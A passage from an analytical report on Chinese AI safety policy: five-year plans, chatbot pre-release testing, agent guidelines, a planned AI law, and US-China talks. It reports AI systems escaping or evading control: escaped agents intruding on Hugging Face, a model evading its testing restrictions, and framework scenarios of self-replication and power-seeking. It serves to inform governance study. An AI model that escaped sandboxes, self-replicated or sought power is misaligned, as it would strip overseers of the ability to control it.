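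Neither defence chapter limits autonomous weapons or requires a person to approve an attack. Such rules could exist in military documents, which governments rarely publish. The outline's safety passage divides rights and liabilities among developers, operators and users, but doesn't mention the armed forces.

### Safety wording from 2017 to 2026

Chinese leaders have written about AI *anquan* in very different kinds of document over these nine years.

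| Date | Document | Key phrase in translation | Main risks addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | 2017 AI plan | "early warning mechanism of AI security monitoring" | Accidents, data misuse, harm to jobs and social ethics |
| March 2021 | 14th outline | "accelerate the innovation of AI security technology" | Cyberattacks |
| July 2024 | Party decision on reform | "AI safety supervision and regulation system" | None specified |
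| April 2025 | Xi Jinping's remarks to the Politburo | "unprecedented risks and challenges" | None specified, apart from foreign dependence |
| August 2025 | AI Plus opinions | "hallucinations, and algorithmic bias" | Accidents and unreliable outputs |
| March 2026 | 15th outline | "full-lifecycle AI risk management system" | Misuse of data, deepfakes and privacy breaches |

The 2017 plan has the broadest list of safety provisions. The State Council wanted "safe, reliable, and controllable" development, a way to trace who was responsible for an AI system, supervision from the design of an algorithm to its use, and preparations for emergencies. Evaluators were to consider a system's complexity, uncertainty and interpretability. The plan also proposed working with other countries to study "robot alienation". The phrase is obscure, but it probably refers to robots that turn against the purposes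 people gave them. If so, it is the closest the plan comes to addressing loss of control, though only as a research topic.

Four years later, the 14th outline had a single clause on AI safety, and its meaning depends on how *anquan* is translated. CSET writes "AI security technology", while *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* has "AI safety technology". CSET's translation fits the context better, because the clause is in a section on cybersecurity and the same sentence calls for a more competitive cybersecurity industry. The drafters were therefore thinking of protection against attackers, and of a product that Chinese companies could sell.

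The Party's Central Committee took a different approach in July 2024, when it called for a system to supervise the *anquan* of AI in its decision on economic and social reform. The passage is about public safety and also covers workplace accidents, food and medicines. Including AI with these suggests the leadership had begun to think of it as a hazard that needs a regulator. The decision didn't specify what the regulator should look for.

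Xi went further in April 2025, when the Politburo, the Party's leadership body of about two dozen people, held its second study session on AI, after one in October 2018. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi called for systems of "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response". ChinaTalk describes his discussion of safety as more forward-leaning than in 2018, and possibly than in any of his earlier statements. It also notes that the wording resembles documents that China's new counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes had circulated at the Paris AI summit that year. This suggests that specialists and the leadership were using the same ideas, though it doesn't prove that the documents influenced Xi's wording.

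Xi used "controllable" in both senses at that session. He wanted AI itself to be safe, reliable and controllable, and he wanted an "autonomously controllable" system of Chinese chips and software. Xinhua's headline mentions self-reliance, applications and orderly development, in that order, and the risks come near the end of the article. DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* finds the session set an expectation of "beneficial, safe, and fair" development. The 15th outline's chapter on AI rules opens with nearly the same three words.

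Four months later, the State Council repeated Xi's call for monitoring, warning and emergency response in its AI Plus opinions and gave examples of the risks. It named hallucinations, algorithmic bias and the "black-box" nature of models, whose reasoning people can't inspect. All three can cause harm without bad intent. For instance, a hospital's diagnostic model might invent a finding, and the doctor would have no way to see why. The examples fit a policy that aims to put AI into hospitals, schools and factories, where unreliable software would soon discourage people from using it.

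### What the 15th outline adds and omits

The 15th outline is the first five-year plan to include Xi's three measures. It calls for managing risk throughout the life of an AI system, with "security monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response". It also promises clearer liability when AI causes harm and stronger systems for registering algorithms, making them more transparent and assessing their security.

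The passage on risk is a big addition compared with the 14th outline, but much of it was already in the 2017 plan, which covered monitoring, early warning, supervision of the whole process and emergency measures. The new outline ranks higher than the 2017 plan, so a ministry that writes a new AI plan now has to make it agree with the outline's passage on risk.

The three measures would have to work together in an emergency. Suppose an AI agent at a power company began changing settings that nobody had told it to touch. Monitoring would have to detect the behaviour, a warning would have to reach other companies using the same model, and somebody would need the authority and technical means to shut the agent down. The outline doesn't discuss any of this or define what counts as an AI emergency. The same measures could equally be used against a wave of deepfake fraud or a leak of personal data.

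*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* finds only three concrete examples of risk in the outline: data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. All three are misuse by people. Planners copied much else from the State Council's AI Plus opinions but left its examples of black-box models, hallucinations and bias out of this passage. The passage also doesn't mention loss of control, or the use of AI to make weapons or break into computer systems. The newsletter considers general wording sensible for a document that has to last five years. That is a fair reason to leave out a particular kind of attack, but not to leave out loss of control, which is more than a passing technical detail.

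The outline's passage on AI doesn't mention political content, but it calls for strengthening existing registration and assessment systems, which regulators use partly to control forbidden content. The part on national security puts "political security" at the top of the agenda, including the security of state power and ideology. None of that part's four chapters names AI as a danger, although it does call for better protection of new technologies against cyberattacks. The outline covers AI under digital policy and leaves it out of the hazards listed under public safety, where the 2024 decision had put it.

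The plan uses much firmer language about foreign dependence than about safety. The chapter on computing calls for an "independent, controllable" system of hardware and software. In EUCLERA's translation, the safety passage doesn't use the word "controllable", so searching the AI chapters for it would turn up the industrial sense and miss the passage on risk management.

Officials were aware of the risks that the outline omits. At the legislative session that approved it, the industry minister, Li Lecheng, said AI must "remain under the control of people", according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*. Qi Xiangdong, who chairs the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin and sits on the national advisory body that meets alongside the legislature, warned that AI with superhuman abilities could escape human control and make cyberattacks much easier. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company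 360, warned of "hacker agents". Both men's companies sell protection against such threats, but their warnings show that people could discuss loss of control openly at the session. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, proposed an emergency system for AI run by several departments, with regular drills, which is more concrete than anything in the outline on emergencies.

### Numbers, deadlines and responsible offices

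None of the national safety goals has a number. Some have deadlines, and the responsible office is usually unclear.

| Goal | Number | Deadline | Responsible body |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI adoption, in the AI Plus opinions | 70 and 90 percent | 2027 and 2030 | NDRC coordinates |
| Computing capacity for AI, in the industry ministry's plan | 9,800 EFLOPS | 2030 | MIIT |
| First AI laws and ability to assess and control security, in the 2017 plan | None | 2025 | Science ministry office for the whole plan |
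| System to supervise AI safety, in the 2024 decision | None | 2029 | None named |
| Monitoring, warning and emergency response, in the AI Plus opinions | None | None | NDRC coordinates the whole initiative |
| AI risk management, in the 15th outline | None | End of the plan in 2030 | None named |

The 2017 plan is the most specific about timing. It called for ethical norms and rules in some areas by 2020, a first set of laws and "AI security assessment and control capabilities" by 2025, and a more complete legal system by 2030. These are real deadlines, but a first set of laws could mean a few articles or a whole code. The plan also created an office in the Ministry of Science and Technology to implement the entire plan, so the officials responsible for safety also had to deliver the research and industry goals.

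The 2029 date comes from the Party's decision, which set it as the deadline for all of its hundreds of reform measures. The decision covers the supervision of AI in one short phrase.

The 15th outline requires officials to assign responsibility for security tasks, which could make its safety goals firmer than they look. If planners count AI risk management as a security task, some department must take responsibility for it, while nobody has the same duty to raise AI adoption. But the passage on AI risk is in the digital part of the outline, and the chapter on implementation doesn't specify whether managing that risk is a security task.

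Two other documents from 2026 give some idea of how officials might interpret it. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* reports that the NDRC promised in its 2026 work report to speed up an "AI safety risk prevention and control framework". A year earlier, the commission had referred only to including safety and ethics in research and applications. This suggests that the NDRC sees at least part of the job as its own, even though it also coordinates the drive for adoption. Chongqing's AI plan of July 2026 sets binding indicators for training data and model outputs. This shows that a local government can set binding numerical targets for AI safety, although Chongqing's indicators measure content.

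Loss of control is harder to measure than the share of unacceptable answers, but planners could still set useful targets for it. They could require independent tests of every leading model before release, or set a maximum time for reporting a serious incident. The outline has a binding limit for particles in city air, so its drafters are willing to set numerical limits on dangers they can measure. They may have decided that the methods for measuring AI dangers aren't ready, or they may not have wanted to commit themselves.

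### How much weight safety has gained

Safety has become a higher priority in state plans since 2021, when it was covered by one clause about cybersecurity. The country's highest plan now includes a system of risk management, and Xi personally backed the issue in the intervening years. The premier's work report for 2026 was the first to call for improving AI governance. Chinese officials look to such changes for guidance, and a ministry official who wants to propose a testing programme can now cite the plan.

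The case that safety remains subordinate rests on what officials must deliver under the plans. The growth goals have numerical targets that provinces can compete on. Chorzempa points out that the outline repeatedly calls for work on AI to "accelerate", much like the American government's AI plan, and that both governments favour open-source AI despite its safety risks. Triolo describes the outline as more driven by security than the last one, by which he means secure supplies of chips and other critical technology. A ministry could meet the outline's demands for this kind of security by buying only Chinese chips, without testing any models for dangerous behaviour.

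Chinese leaders would deny that either development or security must rank above the other. The outline's stated principle is to "consolidate security in the course of development" and to pursue development in a secure environment. Often the same work serves both goals. Hospitals won't rely on a model that invents diagnoses, so reducing hallucinations helps adoption. The principle gives less guidance when the goals conflict, for example if a test found that a leading Chinese model was dangerous and the developer's American rivals were about to release a better one.

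The outline's approach to new industries suggests what officials might do in such a case. It mentions "trigger-based regulation", which the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang explains in the DigiChina collection as letting innovation proceed and intervening quickly when concrete risks appear. She writes that Chinese regulators have been similarly tolerant of generative AI. This approach can work well for deepfakes and fraud, because early cases are visible and do limited damage. It is much riskier for loss of control, because the first clear case could be one that officials cannot reverse. Early warning would reduce that risk only if monitors could recognise dangerous behaviour before it caused harm and officials were prepared to act on a warning that might be false.

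The record so far suggests that safety has gained attention faster than it has gained priority over other goals. None of the six documents requires officials to delay an AI project until it passes a safety test, or gives a named office the power to stop one. Ministries could still create such powers under the outline's general wording, and the 2024 decision gives them until 2029 to build a supervision system.

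## How the safety goals in the plans became rules

Chinese regulators require companies to test AI models before release, although the national plans don't. Since 2023, companies have had to assess and register chatbots and similar services before offering them to the public. These checks mainly cover the content a model produces. They are much less useful for finding out whether the model could help someone build a weapon, or whether its operators could stop the model.

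### What the 2017 plan promised for 2020 and 2025

This table compares the 2017 AI plan's legal and safety goals, as DigiChina translates them, with what China had at each deadline.

| Deadline | Goal | What existed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas | Voluntary principles and an early rule on deepfakes | Met, on a loose reading |
| 2025 | A first set of laws, regulations and ethical norms | Binding rules on several kinds of AI and one clause in a national law | Mostly met, without a general AI law |
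| 2025 | Ability to assess and control AI security | A pre-release assessment that deals mainly with content | Met for content, but not clearly for other dangers |
| 2030 | More comprehensive laws, regulations and ethical norms | A general law in preparation in late 2026 | Open |

The 2020 goal was easy to meet. In 2019 an expert committee set up by the science ministry published eight voluntary principles for AI, one of which was that it should be safe and controllable. A rule that took effect in January 2020 required labels on deepfakes. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, describes the years up to early 2020 as a time of minimal regulation.

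By the end of 2025 China had a working set of AI rules, but most were ministry regulations, which rank below laws. The plan's more specific legal tasks moved slowly. Its drafters wanted quick legislation on self-driving cars, for instance. Nine years after the plan, in August 2026, the legislature received a draft Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

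The drafters also called for research on civil and criminal liability for AI. In October 2026, people interviewed for *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state-run magazine Liaowang, were still asking for a national law to settle basic legal questions. They wanted the law to establish that an AI system is not a legal person, and to divide responsibility among the companies that provide it, the companies that deploy it and its users.

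### Which rules bind companies

| Instrument | Who issued it | Force | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithm rules, 2022 | CAC | Binding | Companies register algorithms and let users turn off personalised recommendations |
| Deepfake rules, 2023 | CAC | Binding | Companies label synthetic media and check users' identities |
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | CAC, NDRC and five other bodies | Binding for services offered to the public | Companies assess and register a service before release |
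| Labelling measures, 2025 | CAC and other bodies | Binding | AI-generated content carries visible labels and hidden metadata |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law, 2025 | National legislature | Law, but addressed to the state | The state supports AI and strengthens risk monitoring |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025 | Standards body guided by the CAC | Advisory | Describes risks and ways to reduce them |
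| Technical standards | Standards bodies | Some mandatory, most recommended | Set out how to test and secure AI |
| AI agent guidelines, May 2026 | CAC, NDRC and MIIT | Policy guidance | Officials are to develop tests and rules for agents |

The algorithm registry began with the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which news, videos or products people see. Regulators worried that personalised feeds would replace the top stories that officials wanted everyone to read. The rules required companies to give the CAC information about their algorithms and to promote "positive energy". Singer and Sheehan consider the second requirement too vague to enforce. They think the registry mattered more because regulators learned from it what information to ask AI companies for and which changes were technically possible.

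The CAC built on this registry when it regulated chatbots. Its April 2023 draft would have made developers guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of all their training data and outputs, which no developer of a large language model could do. Chinese scholars published proposals to soften the draft, and companies including Baidu lobbied quietly for similar changes. The final measures, published in July 2023, adopted many of the scholars' suggestions.

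The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law ranks higher than any of these regulations but, unlike them, puts no specific duty on developers. Singh reported in Business Standard that the legislature first reviewed the draft amendment in September 2025. CGTN's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025) reported that the draft added provisions on the "safe and sound development of AI". The final clause, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It also gives ministries a legal basis for further rules.

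Technical standards can matter more in practice than their legal status suggests. A company may be free to ignore a recommended standard, but it takes a risk if the regulator uses that standard to judge its application. Singer and Sheehan found that the standards written after the 2023 measures were burdensome but gave developers a clearer way to comply.

### How a chatbot reaches the public

Suppose a company in Shanghai has trained a chatbot. The 2023 measures cover services offered to the public in China, so they don't apply while only the company's own staff use the chatbot. To release it to the public, the company must carry out a safety assessment and apply to the CAC's local office, which forwards the application to the national office.

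The main guide to this assessment has been a 2024 technical document called *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, written by the national cybersecurity standards committee. It lists 31 risks:

- eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, separatism, terrorism and false information
- nine kinds of discrimination
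- five kinds of commercial misconduct, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of personal rights, such as harm to health or privacy
- two kinds of inaccurate or unreliable answers in services that need high reliability, such as medical advice.

The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks and checks the model's answers to a sample of 1,000. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The company also needs a set of questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those tested. It uses a third set to check that the model doesn't refuse too many legitimate questions. The company can run the assessment itself or hire an outside evaluator.

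Political content makes up about a quarter of the 31 risks, or slightly less excluding items, such as terrorism and obscenity, that many other countries also restrict. Regulators give it more attention in their own checks. Singer and Sheehan report that specialised CAC teams have audited companies, focusing strongly on whether models respond appropriately to politically sensitive questions.

None of the 31 risks is specifically about helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer system. The list also doesn't include the risk of a model deceiving its testers or resisting shutdown. An October 2023 draft told companies to watch for AI that could deceive people or copy itself, but it set no test for either.

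The testing method would also work poorly for these dangers. A question about explosives could appear under terrorism, but the test only checks whether the model refuses to answer. It doesn't measure what the model could do if someone removed its refusals, which is possible with the open-weight models that many Chinese companies release. A pass mark of 90 percent is far too low for requests for dangerous help, because an attacker can keep asking until one answer works.

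If the regulator accepts the application, the company can launch the chatbot. Singer and Sheehan count 64 generative AI services filed in 2023 and 238 in 2024. In July 2026 Shanghai announced 18 more registered services, including Apple's, according to headlines from Yicai. After launch, the company has to label what the chatbot generates. A picture, for instance, needs a visible notice that AI made it and a hidden tag in the file.

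The rules therefore leave a gap before release, because an AI system can cause harm while its developer is still training or testing it. At that stage, the company in this example wouldn't yet have submitted anything under the 2023 measures. The danger is real, and in July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face had to investigate an intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

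### Loss of control in the two safety frameworks

The CAC's advisory frameworks address loss of control much more clearly than its binding rules do. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the first explicit loss-of-control scenario appeared in the AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024. The framework says it can't be ruled out that a future AI will obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and that it might then compete with people for control.

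The September 2025 version describes how this could happen suddenly. An AI might make an unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then begin to gather resources, copy itself and seek power. This version also adds a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary on the CAC's website, the principle is meant to guard against risks to human survival and development.

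Chinese regulators have described an extreme risk that the 15th Five-Year Plan outline leaves out. If dangerous abilities can appear suddenly, developers would have to test a model repeatedly during training, not just once before release. But the frameworks are advisory, so a company can still register its chatbot without testing for these abilities.

Many Chinese experts consider such scenarios exaggerated, according to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. They argue that an AI could gather resources without limit only if people gave it unlimited money and permissions. Its operators can cap its computing power and spending, restrict which systems it can reach, and shut it down.

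This argument supports strict limits on what an AI system can access better than it supports dismissing the risk. The limits help only if the system can't get around them, and in August 2026 British researchers reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had evaded its testing environment's restrictions. Operators also have commercial reasons to loosen the limits, since an agent that must ask permission for everything saves little time.

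### The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents

This argument has everyday consequences for AI agents, because they can make payments, delete files or control equipment. In May 2026, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued guidelines on agents. The guidelines define agents as systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026).

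The guidelines divide decisions into three kinds: those only the user can make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent can make on its own. A developer might let a shopping agent compare prices freely, require the user's approval before it pays, and let only the user change the bank account. The user also has the right to know what the agent has decided and to overrule it.

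Under the guidelines, the rules for an agent are meant to depend on where people use it. In sensitive sectors, the CAC and the relevant ministry are to decide which uses to allow, and can require registration, testing and recalls. For entertainment and ordinary office work, the guidelines rely mainly on companies' own checks and on the platforms that distribute agents. This makes sense for many risks, since a mistake in a hospital usually does more harm than one in a game. It is less suitable for the risk of losing control of an agent, because an office agent with internet access could do harm far outside the office.

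The guidelines list "loss of operational control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned training data and software vulnerabilities. Reuters reports that the guidelines require developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. In Geopolitechs' translation, however, this passage is part of a programme for developing better software tools and has no deadline or penalty. Regulators would need further rules to make it a duty.

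The wording also shows that much of the work remains to be done. The ministries want to "study" technologies for testing agents' security and "explore" a system for evaluating them, although the 2017 plan set a 2025 deadline for such abilities.

The same guidelines promote the use of agents in 19 settings, from scientific research to government. The news magazine Caixin sees the guidelines as support for the AI Plus Initiative and its 2027 adoption target, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. The officials who are supposed to decide where agents are too risky are therefore also responsible for promoting their use.

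Some related rules are firmer. In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for AI that simulates a human personality and interacts emotionally with users, such as companion apps, according to a guide from the legal publisher Chambers. By October 2026 it had issued the final version, and the government had adopted trial rules on ethics reviews of AI research, Liaowang reports. The companion rules address emotional dependence, especially among children and older people, which is already a visible risk.

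### What companies promise and publish

Singer and Sheehan report that sixteen Chinese companies announced their own safety commitments around the time DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. These were similar to the commitments that companies from around the world had made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.

The commitments are voluntary. Their similarity to the Seoul ones suggests that Chinese developers know what their foreign counterparts consider good practice, but it doesn't show that they follow it. Outsiders would need test results to check that, and it is unclear how many of the sixteen publish them. DeepSeek published results for R1 in Nature in September 2025, but by then anyone had been able to download the model for eight months. The paper compared the safety of R1's answers with that of other models' answers and examined attempts to trick R1 into giving harmful ones.

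The regulatory system gives companies little reason to publish more. A developer has to show the CAC that its chatbot's answers are acceptable, but it can do that in private. Chinese standards provide for outside organisations and security researchers to test open models, according to the Straits Times article. Anyone can in principle examine an open-weight model without the developer's help, which partly makes up for what companies don't disclose. But outsiders usually start testing after release, when nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

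Singer and Sheehan think the state's growing interest in the risks of advanced AI could make companies more cautious about acting alone. When officials paid little attention to these risks, companies had a lot of freedom to set their own policies on them. Companies may now hesitate to depart from what they believe the Party wants. This could discourage a company from publishing alarming test results about its own model, but companies would probably adopt such tests quickly if leaders made clear that they wanted them.

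### The general AI law in late 2026

China still has no general AI law. Singer and Sheehan report that the government put off its plans for one after ChatGPT came out, when it wanted Chinese developers to catch up. In March 2026 the legislature's standing committee promised only to strengthen "legislative research" on AI, and *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* concluded that a comprehensive law didn't look imminent.

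The government became more ambitious two months later, when its annual legislative agenda called for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation and on rules for data, computing power and algorithms, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The legislature's plan, published the same day, was more cautious. Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026) explains that the plan puts AI on its preparatory list, which means officials should research and draft a law, and lawmakers will consider it when circumstances allow.

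On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, again promised to speed up work on a "foundational, comprehensive" law, along with safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life of an AI system, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Three days later the legislature passed laws on subjects including cross-border corruption and Antarctica, but no general AI law, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). At the same session it removed Li Lecheng, who in March had stressed human control over AI, as industry minister.

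Officials have a reason for the delay besides caution about growth. In the Legal Daily interview, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences defends writing narrow rules first and combining them later. Zhi argues that AI in a hospital and AI in a car raise such different problems that an early general law might contain little but principles. Zhi thinks lawmakers should first understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how well existing rules work.

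A general law would still give safety rules more authority than regulations can. Zhi recommends moving algorithm registration and security assessment from ministry rules to a higher level of law within three to five years. Lawmakers could also extend the assessment to models that companies use only internally, or give one office the power to stop a dangerous project. But Zhi also wants to remove legal obstacles to AI development, such as unclear rules on who owns data, and to give innovation a prominent place in the law. A general AI law could therefore help developers more than it improves safety.

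Local governments are trying out possible contents. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local AI laws in 2022. In 2026 the province of Jiangsu and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had bills at the first stage of review, and Guangzhou's was approaching its third reading, according to Liaowang. Hangzhou and Guangdong province had asked for public comments on theirs. All of these bills are formally about promoting AI, but they also gather existing safety rules in one place and add new ones:

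- Jiangsu's draft would require AI providers to explain automated decisions in areas such as healthcare, finance and justice when someone affected asks.
- Nanjing and Hangzhou would allow limited trials of technologies whose risks are still uncertain.
- Hangzhou would try to stop employers from using AI as a pretext for unfair dismissals.

Jiangsu's requirement could be hard to meet with black-box models. A company might have to use a simpler system for such decisions or give a plausible but inaccurate explanation. National lawmakers could learn from Jiangsu's attempt. But *China's AI Policies* points out that local rules that contradict national law are invalid, which limits what provinces can require on their own.

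### The state security minister's proposal

In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, used an article in a magazine published by the CAC to call for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. His ministry handles intelligence and counter-espionage. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) summarises the article.

Chen worries mainly about what hostile people and governments might do with AI. He describes automated accounts spreading political rumours, cyberattacks on important infrastructure, foreign spies collecting data, and Chinese users giving sensitive information to foreign AI products. Reuters adds that he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible threats. He also considers foreign limits on technology exports a risk, and wants more research on Chinese chips and software. These concerns all fall under *anquan*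 in its broadest sense, and neither account mentions a Chinese model escaping its developers' control.

He also wants a national platform to monitor AI risks and issue early warnings, stronger security reviews, closer cooperation among ministries, and faster legislation on AI research, development and use. The platform would carry out the monitoring and warning promised in the 15th Five-Year Plan outline, which doesn't name anyone to run it. If the state security ministry ran the platform, it would have a powerful sponsor, but it would probably concentrate on attackers and political content and might share little with outside researchers. A platform that tracked how AI agents behave could in principle also detect loss of control, but only if someone designed it to.

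### Whether control tightens when China feels strong

Singer and Sheehan argue that China's leaders tighten AI rules when they feel technologically strong and the economy can bear the cost, and loosen them when they feel behind and need growth.

| Period | Technology and economy | Approach to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up; growth of about 6.5 percent | Heavy investment, few rules |
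| 2020 to late 2022 | Confident; growth of 8.4 percent in 2021 | Rules on algorithms and deepfakes, crackdown on big technology companies |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Shaken by ChatGPT; growth of 3.1 percent in 2022 | Softer rules for generative AI, general law delayed |
| Since early 2025 | Confident after DeepSeek; weak economy | Uncertain |

The best evidence for the theory is the change between the two versions of the generative AI measures in 2023. The CAC relaxed its very strict draft within three months, while youth unemployment was above 20 percent. The NDRC, whose main concern is the economy, signed the final version directly after the CAC. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese legal scholar, summed up the new mood in the title of an analysis, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

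But the theory is based on only three completed periods, and even the relaxed measures of 2023 were new binding rules. The government also kept the algorithm and deepfake rules when it became more worried about growth. The economic cycle therefore seems to affect how strict new rules are more than whether China regulates at all.

The years since 2025 are a useful test of whether technological confidence or economic strength matters more, because the two have moved in opposite directions. Singer and Sheehan don't predict which will. In July 2026 an NDRC spokesman said that AI-related industries were growing by more than 30 percent a year and promised faster work on an AI law, according to Now Finance's *AI法丨發改委* (2026). Another official at the same press conference acknowledged that the wider economy still faced difficulties.

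Controls have mostly tightened over this period. The government introduced labels for AI content in 2025 and rules for AI companions in 2026. Officials in Zhejiang province reportedly screened DeepSeek's potential investors, and some of its employees gave up their passports. China Policy reports that Chinese authorities ordered companies in 2026 to unwind a deal involving AI agents. The tightening suggests that confidence in Chinese technology has influenced policy more than the weak economy has.

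The tightening has been selective, though. Restrictions on DeepSeek's staff and on sales of AI companies keep valuable technology from foreigners but don't limit what developers may build. The agent guidelines encourage wide use, and the planned national law is officially about AI's "healthy development". Singer and Sheehan themselves suggest that officials may feel able to relax a little about chatbots, partly because a bad answer reaches one user, while a viral post on social media can reach millions.

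New products are a simpler explanation for many of the recent rules. The CAC wrote rules for recommendation feeds, deepfakes, chatbots and AI companions as each became popular, and rules for agents followed in 2026. If so, regulators would have acted in 2025 and 2026 whether or not DeepSeek had made the leadership more confident. The two explanations would be easier to distinguish if Chinese developers fell far behind again. Singer and Sheehan's theory implies that the next draft rule would then become weaker, while the new-products explanation gives no reason to expect a change.

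Chen's article doesn't fit the theory well. He wants tighter control partly because he sees China as vulnerable to foreign AI that can find weaknesses in its computer systems. Economic worries may lead officials to relax rules on chatbots, but a serious AI-enabled cyberattack could push them to tighten security even if China were behind in technology and its economy were weak.

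## What the planning record means for international agreement on AI safety

Domestic rules can't remove the threat from foreign AI that worries Chen. The CAC can make a Chinese company register its chatbot, but it can't inspect an American model that might attack a Chinese power grid. American officials can't inspect Chinese models either. Both governments therefore have a reason to seek an agreement on AI safety, and China's plans offer some evidence about which agreements it would sign and keep.

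### What China has proposed and signed

Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Two weeks later China joined the United States, Britain and about 25 other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm.

The government's fullest proposal is the Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Unlike China's domestic plans, it sets no numerical targets or deadlines, and no ministry has to report on it. Most of its 13 points are about development, such as computing infrastructure, open-source software and help for poorer countries. The point on safety calls for a system to test AI for risks, and for countries to share information about threats and emergencies.

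The Action Plan gives the United Nations a central role, which is consistent with China's behaviour there. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping developing countries use the technology, and each country co-sponsored the other's. In 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue, both of which the Action Plan had supported. The Straits Times reported that in September 2026 a Chinese diplomat urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid an arms race. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* finds no significant shift on international governance in the plan's outline, only continued support for broad multilateral frameworks and for developing countries.

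China has also founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it on the day the Action Plan came out, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them, but no major Western power. By November WAICO had 38 founding members, but China was still working to make it operational, according to China Daily.

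WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai and aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", the wording Chinese leaders also use at home. Xinhua's summary of the agreement describes a body that promotes cooperation. It mentions no power to inspect companies, issue binding rules or punish members. Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University, told China Daily that the organisation aims to narrow the AI gap between countries as well as address risks.

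UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. He called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The organisation could spread Chinese technical standards to countries that use Chinese models, but it is poorly placed to manage dangers from the most advanced systems, because most of those systems are American.

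China's most specific commitment, and its shortest, is a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in writing. The two countries had held their first official AI talks in Geneva that May. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported that the meeting produced no decisions and no joint statement. Even so, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article, credits it with leading to the nuclear agreement six months later. The agreement has no means of verification. Neither country had to give up anything it was known to want, which may be why they could agree.

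### The US-China talks of 2026

After Geneva, the two governments held no formal talks on AI risks for two years. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to resume. The Chinese foreign ministry announced only that there would be a dialogue between the governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Semafor reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying he wanted "best practices" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

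In July, Xi told the World AI Conference that AI should "always remain under human control" and that the authorities should watch for risks in the technology itself and from its use. He made the same case at the White House in September, while Trump resisted curbs on AI, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

The September summit produced two parallel statements instead of a signed text. Both announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which kinds of incident would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" or "SI", Trump's preferred term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*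 (2026) presents the two statements side by side, and the Chinese one says "AI" throughout.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks on keeping powerful models from non-state actors | A dialogue between the governments, with no agenda given |
| Washington, September | "SI Dialogue", next meeting by November; channel for "SI incidents" | "AI Dialogue", next meeting in November; channel for "AI incidents" |
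| Shenzhen, November | Humans involved in military decisions; some "joint guardrails" | AI "always under human control" |

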